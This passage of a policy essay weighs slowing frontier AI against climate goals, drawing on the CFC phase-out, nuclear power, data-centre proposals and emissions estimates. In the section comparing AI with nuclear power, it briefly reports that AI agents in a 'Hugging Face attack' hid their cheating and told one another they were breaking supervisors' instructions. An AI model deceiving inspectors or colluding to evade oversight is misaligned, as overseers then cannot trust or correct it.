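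His worry about AI here is automation, not catastrophe. He thinks that AI researchers are too eager to match human performance and neglect tools that would make workers more productive. Companies could address this complaint by changing what they build, without slowing down. But software that made biologists much better at engineering viruses would help workers and still be extremely dangerous. The two concerns overlap on systems that companies design to replace people entirely, which AI-risk advocates also have reason to discourage.

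### Who decides which way to go?

Acemoglu would correct the incentives and then let companies and scientists explore. Stirling's complaint that politicians ask "how fast?" but neglect "which way?" is partly about who gets to choose. In later work he argues that governments tend to assume that the technology with the most forceful backers must be good for everybody. Regulators then ask only whether its direct risks are tolerable, often when it is too late to change much. People who think of progress only as faster or slower overlook the powerful interests that set its direction.

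President Trump's reason for rejecting an AI slowdown, that "whoever wins AI wins", fits this description. So does an energy debate in which the only alternative to fossil fuels is using less energy. Stirling wants the public to compare several directions openly and governments to support a variety of them so that established industries do not decide the outcome by default.

This is also a challenge to differential technology development, because somebody has to decide which technologies reduce risk. Nielsen observes that the idea rests on the assumption that more technology will solve the problems technology creates, which shifts power towards people with technical expertise. A list of cleaner aircraft would be little help to a degrowth supporter who wants people to fly less. Sandbrink and colleagues partly accept the point, describing their approach as one way to generate options, which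 people should then judge more broadly.

However, a government that spreads its money evenly over 20 energy technologies may not bring any of them far down its experience curve. Wide consultation also takes time, and AI-risk advocates believe there is little time unless someone slows frontier AI first.

### Make it safe or hold it back?

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and progress, thinks steering technology is much better than a general slowdown, but he disputes a common argument for steering. Supporters often say that people should speed up protective technologies because dangerous ones may be too hard to stop. Crawford replies that most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, so people should want to have them safely rather than stop them.

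Coal does not fit Crawford's view well. Carbon capture, the attempt to make coal safe, has stayed expensive while solar power has become cheap. People have little reason to keep a risky technology once a safer one provides the same benefit. AI fits his view better because it has no complete substitute.

But wanting a technology to be safe can be a reason to wait for it. If a dangerous AI system is six years away and the method for controlling it is ten years away, anyone who insists on safety must either speed up the control method or accept a delay. Crawford also recognises that engineers have usually made technology safer by investigating fatal accidents and fixing the causes, and that this cannot work when the accident is human extinction. The remaining disagreement with supporters of a pause is about whether safety research can keep up without one.

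### Telling in advance which technologies are harmful

Steering works only if people can tell which technologies to speed up, and they have often been wrong. Crawford notes that when X-rays were new, people worried that men would see through women's clothes, and nobody worried about burns or cancer. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. As Sandberg tells it, military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber.

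The American shale gas boom may have delayed green electricity technology, even though gas looked like a safer substitute for coal. Natural gas is much cleaner than coal, so the boom reduced emissions at first, but cheap gas also made improvements to fossil fuel power stations more profitable. According to research that Dechezleprêtre and Hémous review, green patents in electricity fell substantially relative to fossil fuel patents from 2011, and the boom will eventually raise emissions.

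Experts also disagree about technologies they understand well. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which protects a country but may also tempt it to strike first. Solar geoengineering could reduce the harm from warming, but Bostrom has used a form of it as an example of what not to develop, because a single reckless actor might be able to alter the climate. Nielsen doubts that differential technological development is defined well enough to guide long-range decisions. He recommends that independent people with different views regularly reassess each technology.

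Sandberg suggests that a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they come from its defining feature. Physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary bombs because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, because people can learn from early versions. General-purpose technologies are the hardest to judge because they have so many uses, good and bad.

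Frontier AI is therefore a difficult case, unlike solar power, but AI-risk advocates do not need to predict everything it will do. The danger they fear most comes from a defining feature of the technology, its ability to act independently and outperform people at many tasks. The attack on Hugging Face provided evidence of this danger from an early version. Someone can be unsure whether AI will be good for medicine or employment and still see why a system that nobody can control would be dangerous.

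A carbon tax avoids much of the problem of prediction because officials only have to measure emissions, not know whether solar, wind or nuclear power will turn out best. AI policy has no equivalent, since nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe that a company adds by training a model. Regulators have to rely on substitutes such as computing power or scores on safety tests, and rules based on these can miss a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one.

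## Whether one technology can be slowed without slowing others

Someone who wants slower frontier AI and faster clean energy needs a restriction that slows frontier AI but leaves weather forecasting, grid management and other climate work alone. Restrictions can fail on both counts. According to Sandberg, decades of drug prohibition have not stopped people from making and using recreational drugs on a large scale, but they have drastically reduced scientific research on them.

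### When bans hold

Sandberg reviewed past bans and found that they can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body can decide and enforce. Governments could not keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret, but they could restrict access to the materials and key components. Bans on human cloning held because hardly anyone wanted to clone people. Congress restrained online gambling in 2006 by forbidding American banks and card companies to process the payments. American export controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. None of the bans Sandberg reviewed was completely effective.

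Training a frontier model needs infrastructure that is hard to hide. U.S. Senator Sanders's bill to halt data-centre construction, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), cites a planned site in Louisiana the size of Manhattan that would use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. But a finished model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains them can run it on far less equipment than it took to train. Nielsen adds that tiny teams with limited resources can often outperform a frontier system a few years after its release. A ban on training would therefore be more likely to delay a capability by a few years than to prevent it permanently.

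Frontier AI clearly does not meet the condition of low demand, because companies, governments and ordinary users all want more capable models. Few of them want a system that nobody can control, but they may not be able to tell in advance which models would turn out to be uncontrollable.

No single body can decide for both the United States and China, but the chip supply chain has a bottleneck. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Nielsen notes that the United States pressed it in 2018 to restrict sales to China. People in the industry have told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks a rival might need well over a decade to do it. So far, governments have restricted sales to hold back China, not American companies.

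By these tests, the United States and China could probably slow the training of the largest models for a time if they acted together. According to Sandberg's review, bans affect open research and commercial work more than the technology itself, because researchers usually obey the law and businesses avoid lawsuits. This gives supporters of a pause some further encouragement, since the work that AI-risk advocates most want to slow takes place in large companies. But the same caution can also stop work that a restriction was not aimed at. A university team might drop a legal project on power grids because it cannot afford a lawyer to check whether the law covers it.

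### Ozone

Governments removed one group of chemicals from the world economy without holding back the industries that used them. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

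In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew worse and replacements appeared, they agreed in 1990 to a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010, and a fund paid their extra costs. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join was expensive. Every country eventually joined, and the use of ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

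CFCs met Sandberg's conditions unusually well. A few companies made most of them, in large factories. People wanted refrigeration and did not care which gas it used. Some substitutes were not ready in 1987, but the prospect of limits gave chemical companies a reason to develop them. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986.

People kept buying refrigerators and air conditioners throughout the phase-out of CFCs. The Montreal Protocol also exempted essential uses, so makers of asthma inhalers could keep using CFCs for years after the general deadline, until they had a working substitute.

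Many of the gases that replaced CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016. Even so, the Montreal Protocol has prevented a great deal of warming, because CFCs trap heat too.

The ban also survived a violation. After 2012, factories in eastern China illegally produced one of the banned gases, but monitoring stations detected the rise in emissions, scientists traced much of it to the region, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted. A few years of illegal production did little damage, and anybody could measure the gas in the air. A secret AI training run would leave no such trace, and if it produced a system that escaped human control, discovering it afterwards might not help.

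### Nuclear power

Opponents of AI restrictions prefer the example of nuclear power. In his manifesto, Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, for preventing the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power. He considers this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. These opponents argue that people restricted a clean technology out of fear and burned coal instead, and that they are about to make the same mistake with AI.

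The largest estimate of the harm comes from Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. They found that among the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 than before, with the sharpest fall in democracies. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, they calculate that 389 fewer plants were built because of the accident, and that each would have saved more than 800,000 years of life by reducing air pollution, for a total of about 318 million years.

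Makarin and colleagues caution against taking this total literally, and they could not quantify the accidents that the slowdown may have prevented. The calculation also assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without Chernobyl, but the decision to build a reactor that started up in 1985 had usually been made in the 1970s or earlier. American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s, so growth in the United States would have slowed even without the accident.

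Germany provides better evidence, because it closed working reactors and researchers can see what replaced them. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government shut about half of its nuclear capacity and set a timetable for closing the rest. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, used hourly data to train a model that predicts how much electricity each power station produces under given conditions. They then compared what happened with the model's predictions for a Germany that had kept its reactors. Coal-fired power and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, explains that this was true even after allowing for the extra renewables the policy encouraged.

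Germany's nuclear phaseout costs society an estimated €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the research gave a higher total. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports that version's figures, which also include about 36 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide a year.

*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) gives lower annual figures over a longer period. It estimates that Germany could have avoided 230 million tonnes of emissions and 5,800 deaths by keeping its reactors, or about 19 million tonnes and 480 deaths a year over the 12 years to 2023. Fossil fuels supplied 47% of Germany's electricity in 2023 and would have supplied 27% without the closures.

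The deaths are a more serious loss than the effect on the climate. 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide is about two days of global emissions and causes roughly 0.0001°C of warming. The effect on the climate would be much larger if many countries did the same, or if fear of accidents had kept a large nuclear industry from ever developing.

The slowdown may also have made the remaining reactors more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues find that after democracies stopped building reactors, they kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates. Old reactors have more accidents, and new designs are much safer. A badly designed AI pause could have a similar effect if it prevented companies from replacing models with known faults.

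Competitors also took advantage of the fear. After Chernobyl, American politicians who received more money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches but did not speak more often about health or clean air. Sandberg describes competitors doing the same to margarine, which Canada banned from 1886 to 1949 largely because of dairy industry lobbying.

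### Regulation or cost?

The nuclear argument against AI restrictions assumes that regulation stopped reactors from being built. If reactors were simply too expensive, the case is weak evidence of what happens when people hold back a good technology.

Van Doren's *Nuclear Power* reports that the cost of building American reactors more than doubled with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity, whereas solar panels became cheaper as their capacity grew. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* blames rules that changed during construction more than anything else. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Reactors that were under construction during the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and that later opened typically cost 2.8 times as much, excluding interest, as those finished before the accident, because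 builders had to redesign them and redo work.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) studied plants built between 1976 and 1988. IFP, a think tank that promotes innovation, reports that 72% of the cost increase came from indirect costs, such as the pay of engineers and managers, and that most observers think regulation created much of that extra work. The 72% figure is often quoted, but it doesn't measure regulation's share of the increase, because some of the indirect costs would have come from poor management or from building every plant to a different design. Van Doren points out that construction workers were also installing less material for the same amount of labour.

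The direct cost of complying with the rules is too small to explain the decline. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate of about $60 million a year for the average American plant. A one-gigawatt plant that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so compliance adds less than one cent per kilowatt-hour. Regulation must have done most of its damage through delay and rebuilding.

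American utilities also cancelled dozens of orders for reasons unrelated to safety rules. Demand for electricity grew more slowly in the 1970s than they had expected, and borrowing became expensive, which is ruinous for a power station that takes ten years to build. Experts still disagree about how much each cause contributed, and the sides are surprising. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* complains that progressive supporters of nuclear power deny that regulation raised its cost much, while opponents of nuclear power say that it did.

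Nobody has a reliable percentage for regulation's share. Regulation probably accounts for a large part of the rise in American nuclear costs, especially for plants caught halfway through construction, but weak demand and high interest rates would have ended the boom anyway. The German closures are a much clearer case of a government choosing to give up nuclear power, because those reactors were already built and cheap to run.

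Nielsen draws a different lesson from the American experience. The United States never passed a general ban on reactors, but opposition raised costs so much that some kinds were probably never developed. Supporters of slower AI can cite this as evidence that people can hold back a technology with large commercial potential, though climate advocates who want more reactors may see a warning about how far such a slowdown can spread.

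### How far the comparison goes

Whether AI restrictions would repeat the nuclear mistake depends on what people feared, what they lost and what they used instead.

In Germany, people feared an accident whose probability engineers could at least estimate. Makarin and colleagues cite a figure for older American reactors of one case of serious core damage in 20,000 years of operation. For the eight reactors that Germany closed in 2011, that would mean one case every 2,500 years. Even if each case did €500 billion of damage, the expected cost would be €0.2 billion a year. At the observed worldwide rate of meltdowns, which is about three times as high, it would be €0.6 billion. Both figures are well below the €3 billion to €8 billion a year that the closures cost.

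Nobody can do this calculation for frontier AI, because there is no record of catastrophes to count and estimates of the risk range from Ng's one in ten million to the 10% or more that many AI-risk advocates expect. Early evidence also suggests that AI systems may try to deceive the people who inspect them, a problem nuclear engineers never had with reactors. Axios reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

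Slowing nuclear power and slowing AI differ most in what people would use instead. When Germany closed its reactors, it burned more coal, which kills people in normal use. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* notes that nuclear power appears safer than coal per unit of electricity, even counting the expected cancer deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. If companies stopped training more capable AI models, people would keep using current models, specialised AI and their own labour, none of which does nearly as much damage as coal. The main loss from waiting would be the good that better models could have done, above all in medicine.

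The comparison does hold in one respect, since the losses from a nuclear phase-out and from an AI pause would be equally hard to see. Deschenes notes that 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in 2015. He suggests that a nuclear accident is easy to picture, whereas nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular power station. Likewise, if an AI pause kept a drug from being discovered, nobody could identify the patients it would have saved. The nuclear case is therefore a good reason to estimate the losses from a pause before starting one, but it is much weaker evidence that they would exceed the benefits.

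### Which AI climate work uses

A pause on frontier models would do little harm to climate work that relies on other kinds of AI. AI is a general-purpose technology, but AI systems vary enormously in size and purpose.

Specialised weather models learn from decades of observations how the atmosphere changes over time. Google DeepMind trained one of the best known, GraphCast, in about four weeks on 32 chips, and it can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Grid operators use similar predictions of wind, sunshine and demand to decide how many gas power stations to keep ready. In materials research, a model can search a huge number of possible compounds for ones that might make a good battery or solar cell, and automated laboratories then make and test some of them. Other systems search satellite images for regrowing forest.

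In *The AI Climate Hoax*, published by Beyond Fossil Fuels, the energy analyst Joshi (2026) tried to measure how much of AI's claimed climate benefit comes from systems like these. Joshi collected 154 claims from eight prominent sources: four from Microsoft or its staff, two chapters of an IEA report, Google's environmental report, and a paper by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues. For each claim, Joshi recorded the type of AI and the best evidence cited.

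Joshi classed 150 of the claims, or 97%, as involving traditional AI. Only four involved consumer generative AI, meaning tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images for the public, and all four came from one 2023 Microsoft document. He found no example of such a tool leading to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing.

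Joshi defines traditional AI broadly, to include generative models with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot trained only on climate science reports or a model that proposes chemical structures. He also counts as traditional 17 claims about systems that he could not place in a single category. He says none of the 17 involved consumer tools, but even if all of them had, the traditional share would still be 86%.

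A more serious limitation is that Joshi counted claims rather than tonnes of carbon dioxide. One better battery designed with a frontier model could cut emissions more than 50 small improvements to wind forecasts. He also looked only at the examples that accompany the largest estimates of AI's benefits, and not at the computer models behind those estimates.

Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026) shows that environmental groups commissioned the work. According to e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*, Google defended its method for estimating emissions savings, Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not reply. Google's defence does not address the main finding, which is about the type of AI, or fully answer Joshi's criticism of one of Google's examples. Google credited its mapping tool with the emissions avoided by rooftop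 solar panels that the tool helped people install, although many of those people would presumably have bought panels anyway.

David Rolnick's view supports Joshi's classification, even though he co-founded the organisation Climate Change AI to promote machine learning as a climate tool. He is tired of hearing companies excuse AI's energy use by pointing to its climate benefits, because those benefits mostly come from systems quite unlike energy-intensive chatbots. He thinks people could have the climate tools without the chatbots. John Sterman of MIT Sloan makes the related point that most AI today is not aimed at climate solutions.

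The two kinds of AI overlap, however. ClimaX, the weather and climate model that Ng cited to the Senate, uses the transformer, a design that researchers first developed to translate text and that chatbots also use. Both kinds of AI run on the same sorts of chips. Climate scientists could still use existing methods during a pause on frontier training, but they might get fewer new ones. Chips could also become cheaper for them if AI companies bought fewer.

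### What current proposals would reach

The proposals to slow AI differ in what they restrict, and so in how much climate work they would affect.

| Climate use | Data-centre moratorium | Superintelligence ban and pause | Amodei's waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised models for weather and grids | Only where they need a new or upgraded large data centre | Not under the ban | No |
| Specialised models for materials | Only where they need a new or upgraded large data centre | Not under the ban, but possibly under the pause | No |
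| Frontier models for research | Present use continues, but growth is limited | Could stop new models and perhaps some in use | Very little |

The data-centre moratorium proposed in the U.S. Senate would apply regardless of what the AI is used for. The bill counts a site as an AI data centre if companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either racks that use very large amounts of power or liquid cooling, even if it runs no AI. The moratorium would cover upgrades to existing sites as well as new ones.

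Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has liquid cooling and draws nearly 39 megawatts. Scientists use it for climate simulations, among other things. The bill would let them keep using it, but it makes no exception for public research, so the government could not upgrade Aurora or build a similar machine. It would also stop American companies from selling chips for large data centres in countries without comparable laws, which could affect foreign weather services.

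The damage to most specialised work would be small. Training a model like GraphCast takes roughly a thousandth of the power of a 20-megawatt site, so a university could do it on equipment it already has. However, climate scientists who rent computing power would compete with chatbot companies for a supply that could no longer grow, and might have to pay more.

The bill's opening section quotes both the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, so fear of losing control of AI is one of its main motives. Yet it would restrict buildings instead of the capabilities people fear. This makes the bill easier to enforce, because inspectors can find and measure buildings, but less precise.

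According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, as well as any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A weather model could do neither. But the Act would also pause "advanced AI development", which the summary does not define. If regulators defined it by computing power, the pause might cover a very large materials model. If they defined it by breadth of ability, the pause would not cover specialised AI, but scientists could lose access to frontier models, perhaps including some they already use.

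Amodei's waiting period would hardly affect climate work, because it restricts only a company's use of a new model to build its successors. The company could still let a battery researcher use the model. His plan to let regulators block models whose safety had not kept up would affect climate work more, since nobody could use a blocked model for any purpose.

Legislators could exempt climate research from limits on AI, as governments exempted asthma inhalers from the phase-out of CFCs. But the inhaler exemption was easy to check, because the gas went into a small can with a known purpose. A data centre built for weather forecasting could train a chatbot the following week. An exemption for small projects, or for models that can do only one thing, would be harder to abuse.

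### A widening overlap

Joshi collected his claims in September and October 2025, and frontier models have done much more research since then. A general-purpose model can now write the software for a specialised one, search the scientific literature and plan experiments for an automated laboratory. So Joshi's distinction between the AI that helps the climate and the AI that frightens people is probably less clear now.

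How much a pause in AI development would slow climate research depends on how quickly AI progress is speeding that research up. Suppose that frontier models already allow research on battery materials to go 1.2 times as fast as it would without AI, and that each further year of AI progress steadily raises that multiple by 0.2. Over five years, researchers would do as much work as they would have done in 8.5 years without AI. If a one-year pause came at the start and AI then improved at the same rate as before, they would do 7.6 years' worth, or about 11% less. If each year of AI progress raised the multiple by only 0.02, the pause would reduce their work by just 1.4%.

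The loss would fall on technologies still in the laboratory. People could still install the solar panels and batteries that already work, which will provide most of the emissions cuts available in the next few years. If a pause restricted only the training of new models, scientists could also keep using existing ones. For a climate advocate, such a pause would be much easier to accept than a ban that also covered models already in use.

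## Whether faster AI would raise or lower emissions

Some technology leaders use the climate movement's demand for speed as an argument for faster AI development. In 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI listed repairing the climate among the achievements he expected AI to make ordinary. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued the same year that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, so people should bet on AI to solve the problem instead of holding it back to save energy. The economist Nicholas Stern (2024) was more careful, writing in *Green and intelligent*, a guest article for Google, that AI could advance the move to net zero and "give us a chance to stay within 1.5℃".

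If this is right, a pause on AI would harm the climate. But that depends on AI finding ways to cut emissions that people would otherwise lack, and on people using them soon enough to limit warming.

The evidence is strongest for the first step. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted more than two million crystal structures, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar cells. That is over 45 times the number scientists had previously identified, according to the research paper *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025). But much work remains between predicting a crystal and manufacturing batteries with it.

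Deployment of AI in the energy sector is slower. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes a survey of energy companies in which a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier to using more AI. Companies also struggle to get data, since only 10% of the world's electricity consumption falls under open-data policies. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts this slow deployment with the electricity use of AI-focused data centres, which rose by 50% in 2025. More capable AI might help with the skills shortage, but it would not give a grid operator permission to share its customers' data.

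The timing matters more if people rely on AI instead of cutting emissions now. Waiting ten years for a discovery to reach the market, with emissions at today's level, would add about 0.18°C of warming. AI's own emissions are a much smaller problem. Data centres producing 350 million tonnes a year would emit 3.5 billion tonnes over ten years, and an invention that then saved a billion tonnes a year would offset that in three and a half years.

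Betting on AI carries little risk if governments also cut emissions, but a very large risk if they wait for AI to help before cutting them. Schmidt's reason for the bet is also weak, because even if the world misses 1.5°C, it still matters a great deal whether warming stops at 1.8°C or 2.5°C.

### How much AI might save

Stern, Romani and colleagues estimate that by 2035 AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year in three sectors that together produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gases. They convert other gases, such as methane from cattle, into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

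They assume that a new technology spreads along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. How far it has spread depends on whether people can afford it, want it and can easily get it. They rated each of these conditions on a five-point scale, gave more weight to the ones that matter most in each sector, and used the history of similar technologies to convert the ratings into a market share. They then judged how far AI would improve the ratings by 2035. For example, if AI finds proteins that make a plant-based burger taste better, more people will want it and its market share will rise. For electricity and vehicles, they also estimated how much more efficiently people could use the equipment.

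| Sector | Assumed effect of AI | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Up to 20% more output from the same solar panels and wind turbines | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Tastier substitutes and, in the most ambitious case, cheaper ones too | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | More shared journeys and cheaper electric cars | 0.5 to 0.6 |

More than half of the highest total comes from food. In that case, substitutes make up 27% to 50% of the market in 2035, compared with 8% to 14% without AI. That would be a very large change in what people eat in less than a decade, and people also choose meat for reasons other than taste and price.

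The electricity figure is also optimistic, because it uses the top of a range. Better forecasts from AI can help grid operators waste less of the available solar and wind power, but most grids already use the great majority of it.

The estimate also leaves out rebound effects, such as the extra driving that more efficient petrol engines encourage. If AI makes shared taxis very cheap, some passengers will be people who would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, count rebound effects among the main ways AI can indirectly harm the environment. They also examine AI's use in the oil and gas industry, which Stern, Romani and colleagues leave out too. The IEA has estimated that AI could increase technically recoverable oil and gas by 5%.

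Other choices make the estimate more cautious. It excludes half of the world's emissions, where AI might also help. It compares the savings with emissions of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes from all the world's data centres, which is more than the IEA expects, and does not adjust for contracts to buy clean power. Even if the lowest savings coincided with the highest data-centre emissions, AI would still cut emissions by a net 1.6 billion tonnes a year.

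However, Stern and colleagues considered AI only "in its current format and applications". They estimated the gains from using AI more widely, and most of those gains would remain available during a pause on training new frontier models, especially as most of the known benefits come from specialised systems. Their paper therefore makes a good case for using AI to address climate change, but gives little reason to develop frontier models faster.

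The IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI gives a lower estimate. Wide use of existing AI applications could save about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, not counting any breakthroughs. Radio America's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* (2025) gives examples such as finding methane leaks and running factories and heating systems more efficiently. The IEA concluded that fears of AI accelerating climate change were "overstated".

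The IEA's 2026 report estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if companies overcome the barriers to adoption. Unlike the earlier report, it also estimates the effect of the economic growth AI brings, which could raise energy demand by 1% to 4%. The two effects could therefore roughly cancel out. The growth may also be the more likely of the two, because a law firm or software company can become more productive with AI while grid operators still lack digital skills.

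### Gas plants and clean power

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's generation, which Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) puts at 32,402 terawatt-hours. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their consumption grew by 17% that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. The IEA projected in November 2026 that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, and that growth would be faster without shortages of memory chips and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

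The energy AI needs for a given task has been falling by a factor of at least ten each year, and answering a simple question now takes less electricity than running a television for the same length of time. But people keep finding more demanding uses, such as generating video or running AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. Projections of data centres' electricity use are therefore very uncertain. The Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (2025) reported that the IEA's range for 2035 ran from 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours.

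The IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, part of the 2025 report, projected that data-centre emissions would peak at around 320 million tonnes in 2030 and fall to 300 million by 2035. A year later, the IEA raised its 2035 projection to about 350 million tonnes. That is still under 1% of the carbon dioxide people emit today, and it would warm the world by about 0.00016°C a year. These figures include emissions from generating the data centres' electricity but not from making the chips or the steel and cement in the buildings.

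Much of the new electricity will come from fossil fuels. The IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030, and coal to supply about half for Chinese ones. EuroZprávy.cz's *AI převrátila boj se změnou klimatu naruby* reports that, as of August 2026, developers planned about 180 gigawatts of gas plants for American data centres, nearly the European Union's entire gas capacity. Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* puts planned gas capacity for data centres at 11 gigawatts in Canada and 4 in the rest of the world.

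Developers will probably not build most of these plants. In April 2026 the IEA expected only 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas power on data-centre sites by 2030, and found that work had begun on about a fifth of the American projects. Running half the time and emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, 180 gigawatts of gas plants would produce about 315 million tonnes a year, almost as much as the IEA expects from all the world's data centres in 2035. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) also attributes a rise in American coal use partly to the Trump administration's efforts to delay plant closures so that data centres have enough power.

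Data-centre operators are also the largest corporate buyers of renewable electricity. In the European Union, renewables should supply about 70% of their electricity by 2030. Whether these purchases cut emissions depends on what would have happened without them. A contract that pays for a new wind farm adds clean power to the grid, but one that buys power from an existing farm may just shift coal power to other customers. Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, even though it had bought more renewable power, as Schön and colleagues note.

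The Mint article *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that the IEA expects data-centre emissions to rise by 70% by 2030. Since data centres' electricity use will roughly double, each unit of electricity should cause about 15% less carbon dioxide than now. Some of that improvement could come from burning gas instead of coal.

AI companies could help clean energy in a more lasting way by paying for technology that is still expensive. One operator recently ordered the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the size of the previous record. Orders like this could make long-duration storage cheaper for everyone else. They are evidence that AI spending can help clean energy, though a government could pay for the batteries without also paying for the data centre.

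### Adding AI to a climate model

Over a longer period, the economic growth that AI causes could matter much more than the electricity it uses now. The economists Huiying Ye, Richard Tol and Fangzhi Wang estimate both effects up to 2100 in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (August 2026). They adapted DICE, an integrated assessment model of the economy and the climate, which William Nordhaus first developed in the 1990s. In DICE, an imaginary planner divides the world's output every five years between consumption, investment and cutting emissions to make people as well off as possible over the long run.

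Ye, Tol and Wang added an AI sector that competes with the rest of the economy for investment. AI speeds up innovation and lets machines take over more work, so the economy grows faster. Before any climate policy, emissions are

(1 − Ω) × (σ × K + σ_AI × K_AI)

where K is ordinary capital, such as factories, K_AI is AI capital, such as data centres, and each σ is the emissions per dollar of that capital. Ω is the share of emissions that people avoid by using AI, for example to run a grid more efficiently.

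AI therefore affects emissions in three ways. More data centres increase K_AI, faster growth increases K, and useful applications increase Ω. The economists chose values so that these applications save 3 billion tonnes in 2035, roughly midway between the two favourable estimates. The savings can never exceed 10% of emissions. AI also reduces the damage from warming, for instance through better flood forecasts.

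In one of the two scenarios, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did. In the other, it is like a new industrial revolution. Climate policy is weak in both. The average carbon price starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, reaching only about $43 by 2100.

| | DICE without the added AI | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
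|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person in 2100, before climate damage | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Highest warming after 2100 | 5.4°C | 6.4°C | 6.9°C |

AI thus adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in the milder future and 0.8°C in the other. In the milder future, most of the extra emissions come late in the century and their effect continues after 2100, so warming eventually peaks 1°C higher than it would have without the added AI.

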